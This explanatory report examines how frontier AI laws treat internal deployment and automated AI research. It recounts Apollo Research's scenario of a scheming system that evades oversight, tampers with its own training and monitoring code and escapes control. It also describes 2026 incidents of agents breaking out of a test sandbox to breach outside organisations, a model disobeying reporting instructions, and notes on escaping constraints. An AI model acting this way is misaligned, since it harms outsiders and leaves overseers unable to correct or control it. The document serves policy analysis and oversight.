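# Internal deployment and automated AI research as gaps in frontier AI law: the critiques and the replies

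## Frontier AI laws and the meaning of internal deployment

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules. They address very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The laws rely mainly on documentation. Developers must write down how they manage these risks, publish information about new models and notify the authorities of serious incidents.

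Many of these duties begin when a company releases a model. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, which researchers call internal deployment, and it may never release the model. Critics argue that frontier AI laws largely fail to cover internal deployment, and that this gap matters most when companies use their models for AI research, because one model then helps build the next.

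### A model at work before its release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to sell access to it from September. In April its engineers connect the model to the company's code repository and computing cluster. From then until September, the model is in internal deployment. It writes training code for its successor, launches small experiments overnight, reads the results and proposes which changes to keep. By the time customers can use the model, it has helped the company build a good part of the next one.

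*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words but adds that the system must be functioning and performing tasks, so a tool that engineers are still building does not count.

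During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. During testing, staff give the model tasks and use its answers only to evaluate it. In internal deployment, the company uses the model's output in its own work, for example by adding code the model wrote to company software or using an experimental result to choose the method for the next training run. Release, or external deployment, gives people outside the company access to the model.

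These activities overlap. A model in daily use may still receive further training, and one team may keep testing it while another relies on the code it writes. Kwon and Casper think this overlap is normal inside a developer. An internal system has no customers who need a stable version, so the company can keep adjusting it and connecting it to other systems, with no obvious checkpoint between development and use.

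Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* covers two incidents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026. They show where the line between testing and internal deployment can fall. In one, models broke out of an isolated environment during a test of cyber skills and entered a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. This was testing under the definitions above. In the other, an unreleased model posted benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, against OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI took this model down and, according to its safety researcher Micah Carroll, later redeployed it with better safeguards, at least internally. So a company can stop and restart internal deployment by an identifiable decision, at least for a whole model. This is some evidence that a legal rule could apply to such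 a decision, but it does not settle when the use of a gradually changing system begins.

The New York and Illinois acts refer to "internal use" rather than "internal deployment" because they define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Neither act defines "internal use" or limits it to models that the company keeps to itself, so its natural reading also covers a developer's own use of a model that is already on sale. The researchers' word "exclusively" would exclude that case, although Kwon and Casper's opening example is Claude Code, a programming tool that its developer, Anthropic, also sells.

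### How internal systems differ from released ones

Stix and colleagues use "system" to mean a model together with the parts around it, such as its prompts and the databases it draws on. Under this definition, the same model can be part of two quite different systems, one for customers and one for staff.

The version customers use is typically trained to refuse harmful requests and comes with content filters and usage limits. Kwon and Casper write that companies often give their own researchers a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The company knows who its employees are and controls their work environment, so it accepts more risk in exchange for a more useful tool. The staff version may also have permissions that no customer gets, allowing it to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

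Employees may also have more control over a system's settings than customers, who work through an interface that meters and logs requests. An employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) or connect the system to new tools. One person with the right permissions could then make the system cause harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Some companies may also let several AI systems pass tasks among themselves with little human oversight. Kwon and Casper warn that such arrangements can produce behaviour that no single system would show alone.

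The uses also differ, and some have nothing to do with AI research. A company could give an internal system full access to detailed records of its users' behaviour to make its product more engaging, or use one to plan business strategy from confidential data. Kwon and Casper count these among the high-stakes applications, but the legal debate has focused on AI research and loss of control.

Outsiders cannot tell how typical this picture is. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Stix and colleagues quote, says that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that companies use internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but add that there is no public evidence either way. OpenAI has since disclosed that the models in the Hugging Face incident included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, which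 confirms that such versions exist inside a leading developer. However, OpenAI was testing that version, so the incident does not show how often staff use one for ordinary work.

### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and engineering. It comes in degrees. A model may only write code that a person specifies and checks. With more automation, it may design an experiment, run it and interpret the result while people choose the problem. In the most complete form, the system would also choose the problems.

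Most of the public evidence concerns code. Stix and colleagues note that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code by late 2024. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer, and OpenAI disclosed that it had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Statements about research itself are vaguer. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as aiming for "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

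The companies reported all of these figures, and the share of code that models write is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. A developer could have a model do nearly all its programming and still have to wait for good ideas, computing power, or experiments that take weeks to run.

Recursive self-improvement is automated AI research running in a loop. A model helps build a successor that is better at AI research, that successor builds an even better one, and people contribute little or nothing. For the loop to accelerate, each new model must improve at research in particular, and by enough to outweigh whatever makes the next step harder. Automated AI research can therefore exist without recursive self-improvement, as in a company whose models write almost all the code but whose people still choose the methods and judge the results.

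Automated AI research is closely connected to internal deployment because a model that does a company's research needs access to its private code and computing cluster. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its models in private shapes which models the public gets later, and how soon. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in these companies, so the company that automates their work first can pull further ahead, and may then release less to keep its advantage. That last step is a prediction, and a company that pays for its computing by selling access to models also has a strong reason to keep releasing them.

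### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is already in effect. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Effective date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | In effect | 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
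| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Approved; companies choose whether to sign | Published 10 July 2025 | No separate enforcer; the Commission enforces the Act |
| California SB 53 | In effect | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives filings |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives filings |
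| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency agency receives filings |

In Europe, the Act sets the duties, and the Code specifies measures that companies signing it can take to meet them. Kwon and Casper treat the Code as decisive for signatories because it determines in practice when the Act's obligations begin.

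Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53*, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026 (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026). He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Committee staff at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, using transparency to secure safety and accountability.

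New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment containing the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repeals and replaces the earlier article of the statute, so accounts of the original bill are not a reliable guide to the law that takes effect in January. To prepare for it, the state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. A week later the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

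Illinois was the last of the three states to act, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its requirement of an annual independent audit as the step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties take effect in an odd order. From January 2027 a large developer must send the state summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't have to publish a framework describing how it makes such assessments until a year later. The gap may matter little in practice, since a developer that also falls under California's law must already have a framework.

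In New York and Illinois, the Attorney General and the office or agency that receives the filings have different enforcement powers. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The office or agency can impose penalties itself only for failures involving the registration statement, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

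Federal action could still change how state AI laws apply. On 11 December 2025 the White House issued an executive order signalling that it intends to override these laws, though Orzechowski and colleagues point out that the order does not itself do so. New York's office may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois allows the same for its act more broadly, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

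### Four questions and two replies

A legal duty can miss internal deployment because of which companies it covers, what event triggers it, what it requires, or who can check compliance, so these questions need separate answers.

A single statute can contain some duties that depend on a model's release and others that do not. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and anyone can check whether it has been published. The act also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is normally due every three months rather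 than at release, and it is confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

Critics such as Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI laws inherit the assumptions of product regulation, in which development ends before use begins and danger comes from use by outsiders. They say that the laws' scope is unclear, that compliance checks cannot keep pace with changing internal systems, and that regulators cannot find out for themselves what a company is running. One reply is that existing rules already cover internal use. Its defenders can cite the internal-use clauses in the state laws. They can also cite Stix and colleagues, themselves critics, who found that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts they examined. The other reply is that internal use is too sensitive to regulate closely, because oversight could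 expose trade secrets and security arrangements and interfere with research before any product exists.

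## How internal deployment became a policy concern, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 American officials and lawmakers were already trying to regulate AI models before release. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a large model and to assess its risks before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The risk assessment requirement would have covered internal deployment, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

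### Apollo Research's warning

Neither measure treated internal deployment as a separate subject. Stix and colleagues did so in April 2025, writing that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced systems "appears absent". They thought there was little time to act because the heads of several developers expected human-level AI within four or five years. Earlier that year, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had argued that tests timed for public release come too late.

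The word "appears" matters because Stix and colleagues had very little evidence. They found that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and that it took more than a year to release Voice Engine, a tool that imitates voices. An Anthropic employee had told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. These cases are evidence of a long gap between finishing a model and releasing it, but not of what rules the companies followed in the meantime. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for using part of the Voice Engine gap for safety research.

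Their case for expecting weak internal rules therefore rests mostly on incentives. A developer has commercial reasons to make the customers' version safe, because failures hurt its reputation and a reliable product sells better. Those reasons are weaker when only staff use the system. The authors expect companies to often discover an internal system's faults by running into them at work.

### A misaligned system in the research pipeline

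In one of the report's two scenarios, a company hands AI research to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

AI systems could acquire unintended goals in several ways. Developers may mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour during training, or a model may behave well in training but differently in new situations. Stix and colleagues add the more general hypothesis that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference. If so, a system with an unintended goal has a reason to hide that goal until nobody can stop the system.

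In the paper's example, the company sees no problem with the system and assigns it simply to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and its developers respond by giving it larger projects and more autonomy. It then meets obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. When it quietly works around an obstacle, it gets more done, which reinforces the behaviour. Over many rounds, seeking resources and avoiding oversight become stable habits. Because the system also works on the company's training and monitoring code, it could tamper with its own training, weaken safety research or hide its activity. By the time anyone notices, so many copies may be running in so many places that the company cannot regain control.

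Faster progress would leave people less time to notice, and the authors roughly calculate how much faster it could get. They start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, so a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that an AI system "triples" this rate, which they take to mean a ninefold improvement a year. Since the square root of nine is three, the company would then make a threefold improvement, previously a year of progress, in six months.

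This describes a doubling of the pace. If research went three times as fast, one year would bring three years' worth of progress, a 27-fold improvement, and a year's progress at the old pace would take four months. Neither version is a forecast, because the size of the speed-up is an assumption. A steady doubling is also not yet recursive self-improvement.

Some steps of the scenario have more evidence than others. By April 2025 researchers had observed clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments and measured steady gains on research engineering tasks. But Stix and colleagues cite no case of a system acquiring, through its work at a company, a lasting habit of seeking power. They present that step as hypothetical, and much of the scenario depends on it.

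### Power that builds up unseen

In the other scenario, the danger comes from the AI system's operators, and the system may do exactly what they want. A company automates its research, and its models improve very quickly, mostly through better software. Because this requires no large new data centres, outsiders who track purchases of chips and electricity notice nothing unusual. The company can then run an enormous workforce of AI systems around the clock and outcompete human-staffed firms in almost any industry it enters. Regulators are too slow to respond, and the AI workforce does not strike as human employees might.

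Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which this could turn into political power. In the first, governments come to depend on the company's models for critical strategic work, and whoever controls the models gradually gains influence. In the second, an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest system stage a coup, using it for persuasion and hacking that would once have required many accomplices and left a paper trail. If the armed forces also rely on AI, the group could exploit that to take command of military systems.

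The secrecy in this scenario assumes that software alone can drive the acceleration. If faster research also requires many more experiments, the company would have to buy more computing power, which outsiders could notice. The scenario still matters for the legal debate because it could happen even if misalignment were solved. A law that only required developers to test whether a model might escape their control would therefore not address it.

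### What the report recommended

Stix and colleagues recommended that companies extend their frontier safety policies, the voluntary documents in which they commit to tests and safeguards, to cover internal deployment. They advised companies to test a model for scheming before staff begin to use it, and to set out in a separate usage policy who may use it and for what. They also wanted companies to share their test results and a description of the system with selected staff and government agencies before internal deployment, and to work out emergency plans with governments.

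Two new bodies would run this arrangement. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test the system, limit access to it and report its findings. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company may use the system at all. The paper describes advantages to staffing the board with independent outsiders, who would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. Companies would have to act only when a model met certain warning conditions, or "tripwires", so developers of less dangerous models could carry on as before.

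Apollo's plan is milder than the precedents that Stix and colleagues collected from other industries. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess Ebola virus, and a manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test a new, unregistered pesticide. In both cases a public authority can refuse permission long before anyone sells a product. Under Apollo's plan, the AI company would appoint the board and write the policies itself. Stix and colleagues say that this reflects the limited scope of their report, not a view about where intervention would work best.

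### Theft, misuse and the text of the laws

Stix and colleagues mostly set aside theft and misuse. They mention an employee who tampers with the next model's training so that later models stay loyal to that employee, and a foreign state that steals a model or secretly runs its own jobs on the company's computers. They refer readers to forthcoming work by Ashwin Acharya and colleagues for threats of this kind.

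In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, published *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* by Acharya and Oscar Delaney. The paper treats a developer's unreleased models as both a national advantage and a target for theft, sabotage and misuse. Officials who doubt the scheming scenario can still accept this argument, because it does not assume that models have goals of their own.

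California and New York had already enacted laws with clauses on internal use when Kwon and Casper published their comparison in January 2026. Kwon and Casper set out to check whether their criticisms of scope, compliance checks and regulators' knowledge apply to the European rules, the two state laws and a proposed federal statute, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They also examined why the weaknesses persist. They said they hoped lawmakers would decide deliberately how to treat internal deployment.

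The federal bill introduced in September 2025 shows the problem most clearly. It would have officials evaluate models for scheming and loss of control, but its enforcement powers would apply only when a developer releases a system externally. Regulators could demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this kind of problem circular, because regulators need information that they could compel companies to disclose only if oversight were already in place.

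The argument rested on incentives, hypothetical cases and the wording of laws until the summer of 2026, when the companies themselves disclosed real incidents.

### The incidents of 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of the model behind the GitHub posting, which it had trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that existing tests had not caught. According to IT Brief UK, the posting came from an internal evaluation in which the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. The model found an improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to report its results only in Slack, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions and posted them on GitHub.

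The known harm was small. A result that OpenAI wanted to keep private became public. But OpenAI appears to have waited at least ten weeks to disclose the incident, according to Transformer, which dates it to early May or before. In May, the company celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning its misbehaviour.

OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests from the failures, working on the model's alignment and giving users more visibility and control. It also began to monitor whole sequences of the model's actions. OpenAI reports that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, and it sees the episode as support for deploying models gradually. The episode also bears on Apollo's proposal to test models before internal use, because OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed these failures, which appeared only once the model was in use. A law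 that required testing before internal use but nothing afterwards would have the same weakness.

The Hugging Face breach had an outside victim. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The public first learned of the attack when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it announced the incident the next day.

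METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Transformer, the database the agents reached included the answers to their test. METR interprets the attack as mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

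Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which took place in April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Outsiders therefore learned of the earliest evaluation about three months after it took place.

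The breaches at Hugging Face and the three other organisations are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the danger was like that of a new aircraft crashing into people on the ground during a test flight. A safety duty that began at release would have come too late for Hugging Face, and one commentator doubted that even the state laws' incident-reporting rules would have covered the breach.

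But these breaches happened during tests, while the critics focus mainly on the internal use of models for real work. A law that covered only such use could miss the events that have done the most damage so far. To include them, it would also have to cover the testing of powerful models.

None of the incidents involved harm from automated research. The GitHub model was doing AI research when it disobeyed, but its result was an improvement, and the problem was where the model posted it. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI did not report in either case that a model had corrupted an experiment or sabotaged its successor.

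Transformer relays a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. This is the closest thing to Apollo's scheming scenario, but the account does not establish that a later model ever used the notes. Transformer also points out that a model could bias research in small ways that would be very hard to catch, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, nor is it evidence for the critics.

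### Beyond the specialists

After July, outside researchers were no longer the main people saying that internal models could be dangerous. OpenAI's August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. It cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra, a model then in preparation, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. In July, more than 1,000 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

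Federal policy was still tied to model releases. The same CBS News article describes an executive order of June 2026 that asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Because that period is counted from release, the order sets no date for access to a model that is never released. The White House had finished its testing framework by early August but had not published it by September, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered models that companies use only internally.

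The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that works mainly on voting, the courts and government power, took up the subject that autumn. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (29 September 2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), published six days later, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. That argument is close to the one Stix and colleagues made in April 2025, but it came from an institution outside the AI safety field.

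The worry about concentrated power also reached the general press, though there it became an argument against holding models back. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warns that if regulators held back several generations of powerful models, the few people with access would acquire great power, and the eventual release would bring a sudden jump in capability. Stix and colleagues feared that companies would choose to withhold their best models, while the Mint article is about governments forcing them to. Both would leave a wide gap between the models insiders can use and those available to everyone else.

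By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relays this from an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Some of the sources also described internal models that give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors, a claim outsiders cannot check. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which covers the same report, adds that nobody has achieved fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.

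It is hard for outsiders to measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Brinton estimated the gap in a 24 November forum post, *If it's not safe for the public*, using a METR chart that dates each internal Anthropic model by when most employees could use it. He calculated that between late February and late September 2026, the best internal model led the best public one by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its model Fable. This is one reader's calculation, and index points do not convert directly into faster research.

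According to Mint, the government imposed export controls on Fable in mid-June, and Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The restriction on release widened the gap between staff and public access, at least on Brinton's numbers. If a law makes release harder but leaves internal use alone, a developer can respond by keeping its best model for its own research.

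## Why duties attach at release: the product-safety model

Frontier AI laws tie many duties to release. Kwon and Casper argue that this is because the laws inherit the assumptions of product regulation, which covers goods such as toys, cars and medical devices. A toy maker, for example, tests a new design for dangers such as small parts that could choke a child. If the toy passes, the maker certifies that it meets the legal requirements and starts selling it. The maker then watches for accidents and recalls the toy if it turns out to be dangerous.

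The EU AI Act follows this cycle closely. Its first stated purpose is to improve "the functioning of the internal market", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The European Commission's *Article3*, which lists the Act's definitions, defines a term for each step. In a "conformity assessment", a provider shows that a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, meets the Act's requirements. The provider then uses a CE marking to indicate this to buyers. Once the system is on sale, the provider collects experience from its use through "post-market monitoring", and a recall can take it out of service. The Act's definition of conformity assessment covers only high-risk systems, so general-purpose models have no such certificate, though their duties are still written in market terms.

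The cycle suits toys because development ends before use begins. A toy on a designer's bench endangers hardly anyone outside the company, and the toy in the shop is the same as the one that passed the test. One check between the factory and the shop can therefore catch most problems. Product law also allows for later changes. The EU Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. But the definition covers only changes made after a system has gone on the market or into service.

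A frontier model can break all of these assumptions. The developer in the earlier example finishes training a model in March, uses it internally from April and sells it from September. In July the model is doing important work while engineers are still changing it. It could also harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face during a test. The version sold in September may differ a good deal from the one the company tested in the spring.

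### The words that trigger the duties

"Placing on the market", one of the EU Act's two terms for a product's release, means first making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the Union market. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge, so a company that gives away a chatbot to attract customers has placed it on the market.

"Putting into service" means supplying an AI system to a deployer for the first time, or supplying it "for own use in the Union". A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. The words "own use" show that European product law can attach duties to products that nobody sells, such as a machine a factory builds for itself.

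However, this second term applies only to AI systems. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the article on the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing on the market. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, that would exclude an unreleased model used to write training code for its successor, although Pistillo and others defend readings that bring internal use into scope.

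The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same definition. Neither act requires a market or a payment, so a private preview for one business customer would count. Giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer can send an unreleased model to an outside tester without triggering any duty that depends on deployment. Neither act defines "third party", so it is somewhat unclear whether a transfer to a sister company counts.

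| Term | Law | What the developer makes available | To whom | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | EU AI Act | An AI system or a general-purpose model | Users or distributors on the Union market | Not mentioned |
| Putting into service | EU AI Act | An AI system | A deployer, or the provider itself, in the Union | Included |
| Deploy | SB 53 and RAISE Act | A frontier model | A third party, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Excluded |

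The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is similar to the state laws on this point. It defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer" (quoted in Kwon and Casper).

### What a developer owes at release

In California and New York, the main duty that depends on deployment is publishing a transparency report, which is due no later than the deployment. In the example above, the report would be due in September, five months after the company's engineers began using the model.

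Much of the report is information for customers. It must list the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. It must also give the model's release date, which a model kept inside the company would not have. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that AI companies usually publish with a new model.

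The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' requirements for transparency reports and frontier AI frameworks identical. The report requirements do match item by item, but the framework requirements differ slightly because New York requires developers to describe their approach "in detail".

The transparency report is the only document under these laws that shows the public how a particular model did in a risk assessment. A large developer's framework is also public, but it describes general methods, and the summaries of internal-use assessments go to the state in confidence. If a developer never releases a model, the public may never see its assessment results.

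Both acts also contain duties that don't depend on release. Large developers must publish and follow their frameworks whether or not they have a model on sale, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Both acts define catastrophic risk as a risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The legislators therefore recognised that a model could be dangerous before its release, but they required a public account of each model's risks only when it is released.

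According to Kwon and Casper, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must provide a detailed Model Report, including evaluation results, when they place a model on the market. But Pistillo distinguishes the event that brings a model under the AI Act from the period the Act's duties cover. The provider of a covered model must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life cycle, including development. Signatories to the Code may continue developing or using the model only if they find those risks acceptable.

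So a developer that plans a September release should already be managing the model's risks in April. But a developer that uses the same model in the same way, and never intends to release it, can argue that the duties never began, even though the danger to outsiders between April and September would be the same.

### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued against this kind of timing in January 2025. It addressed voluntary safety policies and outside testing, including METR's own earlier work, which focused on checking models shortly before public release. METR argued that a company can endanger people who have no dealings with it merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. It accepted that checks just before release make sense for products that mainly endanger the consumer, and that they would make sense for AI if most of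 the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

Theft is the clearest case. A thief who copies a model's weights can misuse the model directly, and one who learns the developer's research methods can build a similar model. Testing before release does little to prevent either. METR adds that undoing a model's training is much harder than ending its use. Withdrawing a model from customers or staff ends the misuse that depended on their access, but the weights still exist and someone could still steal them. Even a legal duty that began with internal deployment would come late for theft, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model is trained.

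The state laws already depart from the product-safety model by covering the security of unreleased weights. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects these weights, and it must follow that framework, but it can set the level of protection itself.

An employee might also misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR thinks society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. A test just before release comes too late to prevent earlier misuse. Testing sooner could show that a model is good at hacking, but the company would still have to restrict and monitor what its staff do with it, which METR also recommends.

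METR's other concern is a model that acts on goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could sabotage further AI research, copy its weights to outside computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone decides to use the model for work. METR cited no actual case. The 2026 breaches have since confirmed that models can attack outsiders before release. They are much weaker evidence of lasting goals, because the agents were working on hacking tests that companies had given them.

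METR also objects to the secrecy itself. Its example is an image generator with no safeguards that can make realistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such a tool exists may be fooled by pictures they might otherwise suspect. This is a reason to tell the public about a capability even if the company never releases the model. METR concedes that keeping a model secret offers some protection from theft, and it compares responsible disclosure to the handling of newly discovered software flaws, which researchers don't have to announce immediately.

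METR therefore recommends that companies forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, test it for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and secure the weights of current models before building stronger ones. It still thinks testing before release is probably necessary. Its argument is a good reason to add earlier duties, but not to abolish the later ones. METR does not estimate how much of the total risk arises before release, so a legislature cannot use its argument to decide how to divide effort between the two periods.

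### A model that keeps changing

Under what Kwon and Casper call static compliance, a developer assesses a product at one point, and the law then treats the result as valid until the next review. This works badly if the product changes constantly, and checking earlier would not solve the problem.

In one example, a company assesses an internal system in January. Throughout February, its engineers fine-tune the model daily, connect it to new tools and change the workflows around it. None of these changes looks important alone, but by March the system may be able to do things it could not do in January. Training on the company's own code, for instance, could make it much better at finding its way around the company's computers. The system may also have split into variants for different teams, each changing separately.

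California and New York require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper object that a company could classify each day's change as immaterial and never disclose the cumulative change. The acts' wording leaves a wider gap, because these disclosures are part of the transparency report, which a developer must issue only when it deploys a model. Even a change that the company considers substantial does not require a new report while the model stays inside the company.

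That leaves the periodic summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally due every three months. It could arrive after weeks of unassessed changes. And because it summarises "any assessment" the developer has made, the deadline does not in itself require the developer to test the model again.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to solving the problem because it ties new evaluations to changes in the model, such as more computing power for training or running it, or new tools or permissions. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier justification for considering the model safe. Kwon and Casper object that the company makes this judgement itself, so here too it could dismiss a series of small changes one by one.

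A rule could address that weakness by comparing the current system with the last version the company assessed instead of the previous day's version. SB 53 already requires developers to add up the computing power used for a model's original training and all later fine-tuning and other material modifications when they work out whether it counts as a frontier model. The act has no similar rule for deciding when changes to an internal model call for a new risk assessment.

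Kwon and Casper's example is hypothetical, and they give no data on how often companies retrain the models their staff use. Developers also update released models, so internal models differ from external products only in degree here. But a single check can fail even if nobody changes the model, as OpenAI's early tests of its long-running model did.

### Medicines, reactors and pathogens

Regulators in other fields get involved well before a sale. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear facilities, where they have real-time access to monitoring data. METR gives the example of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

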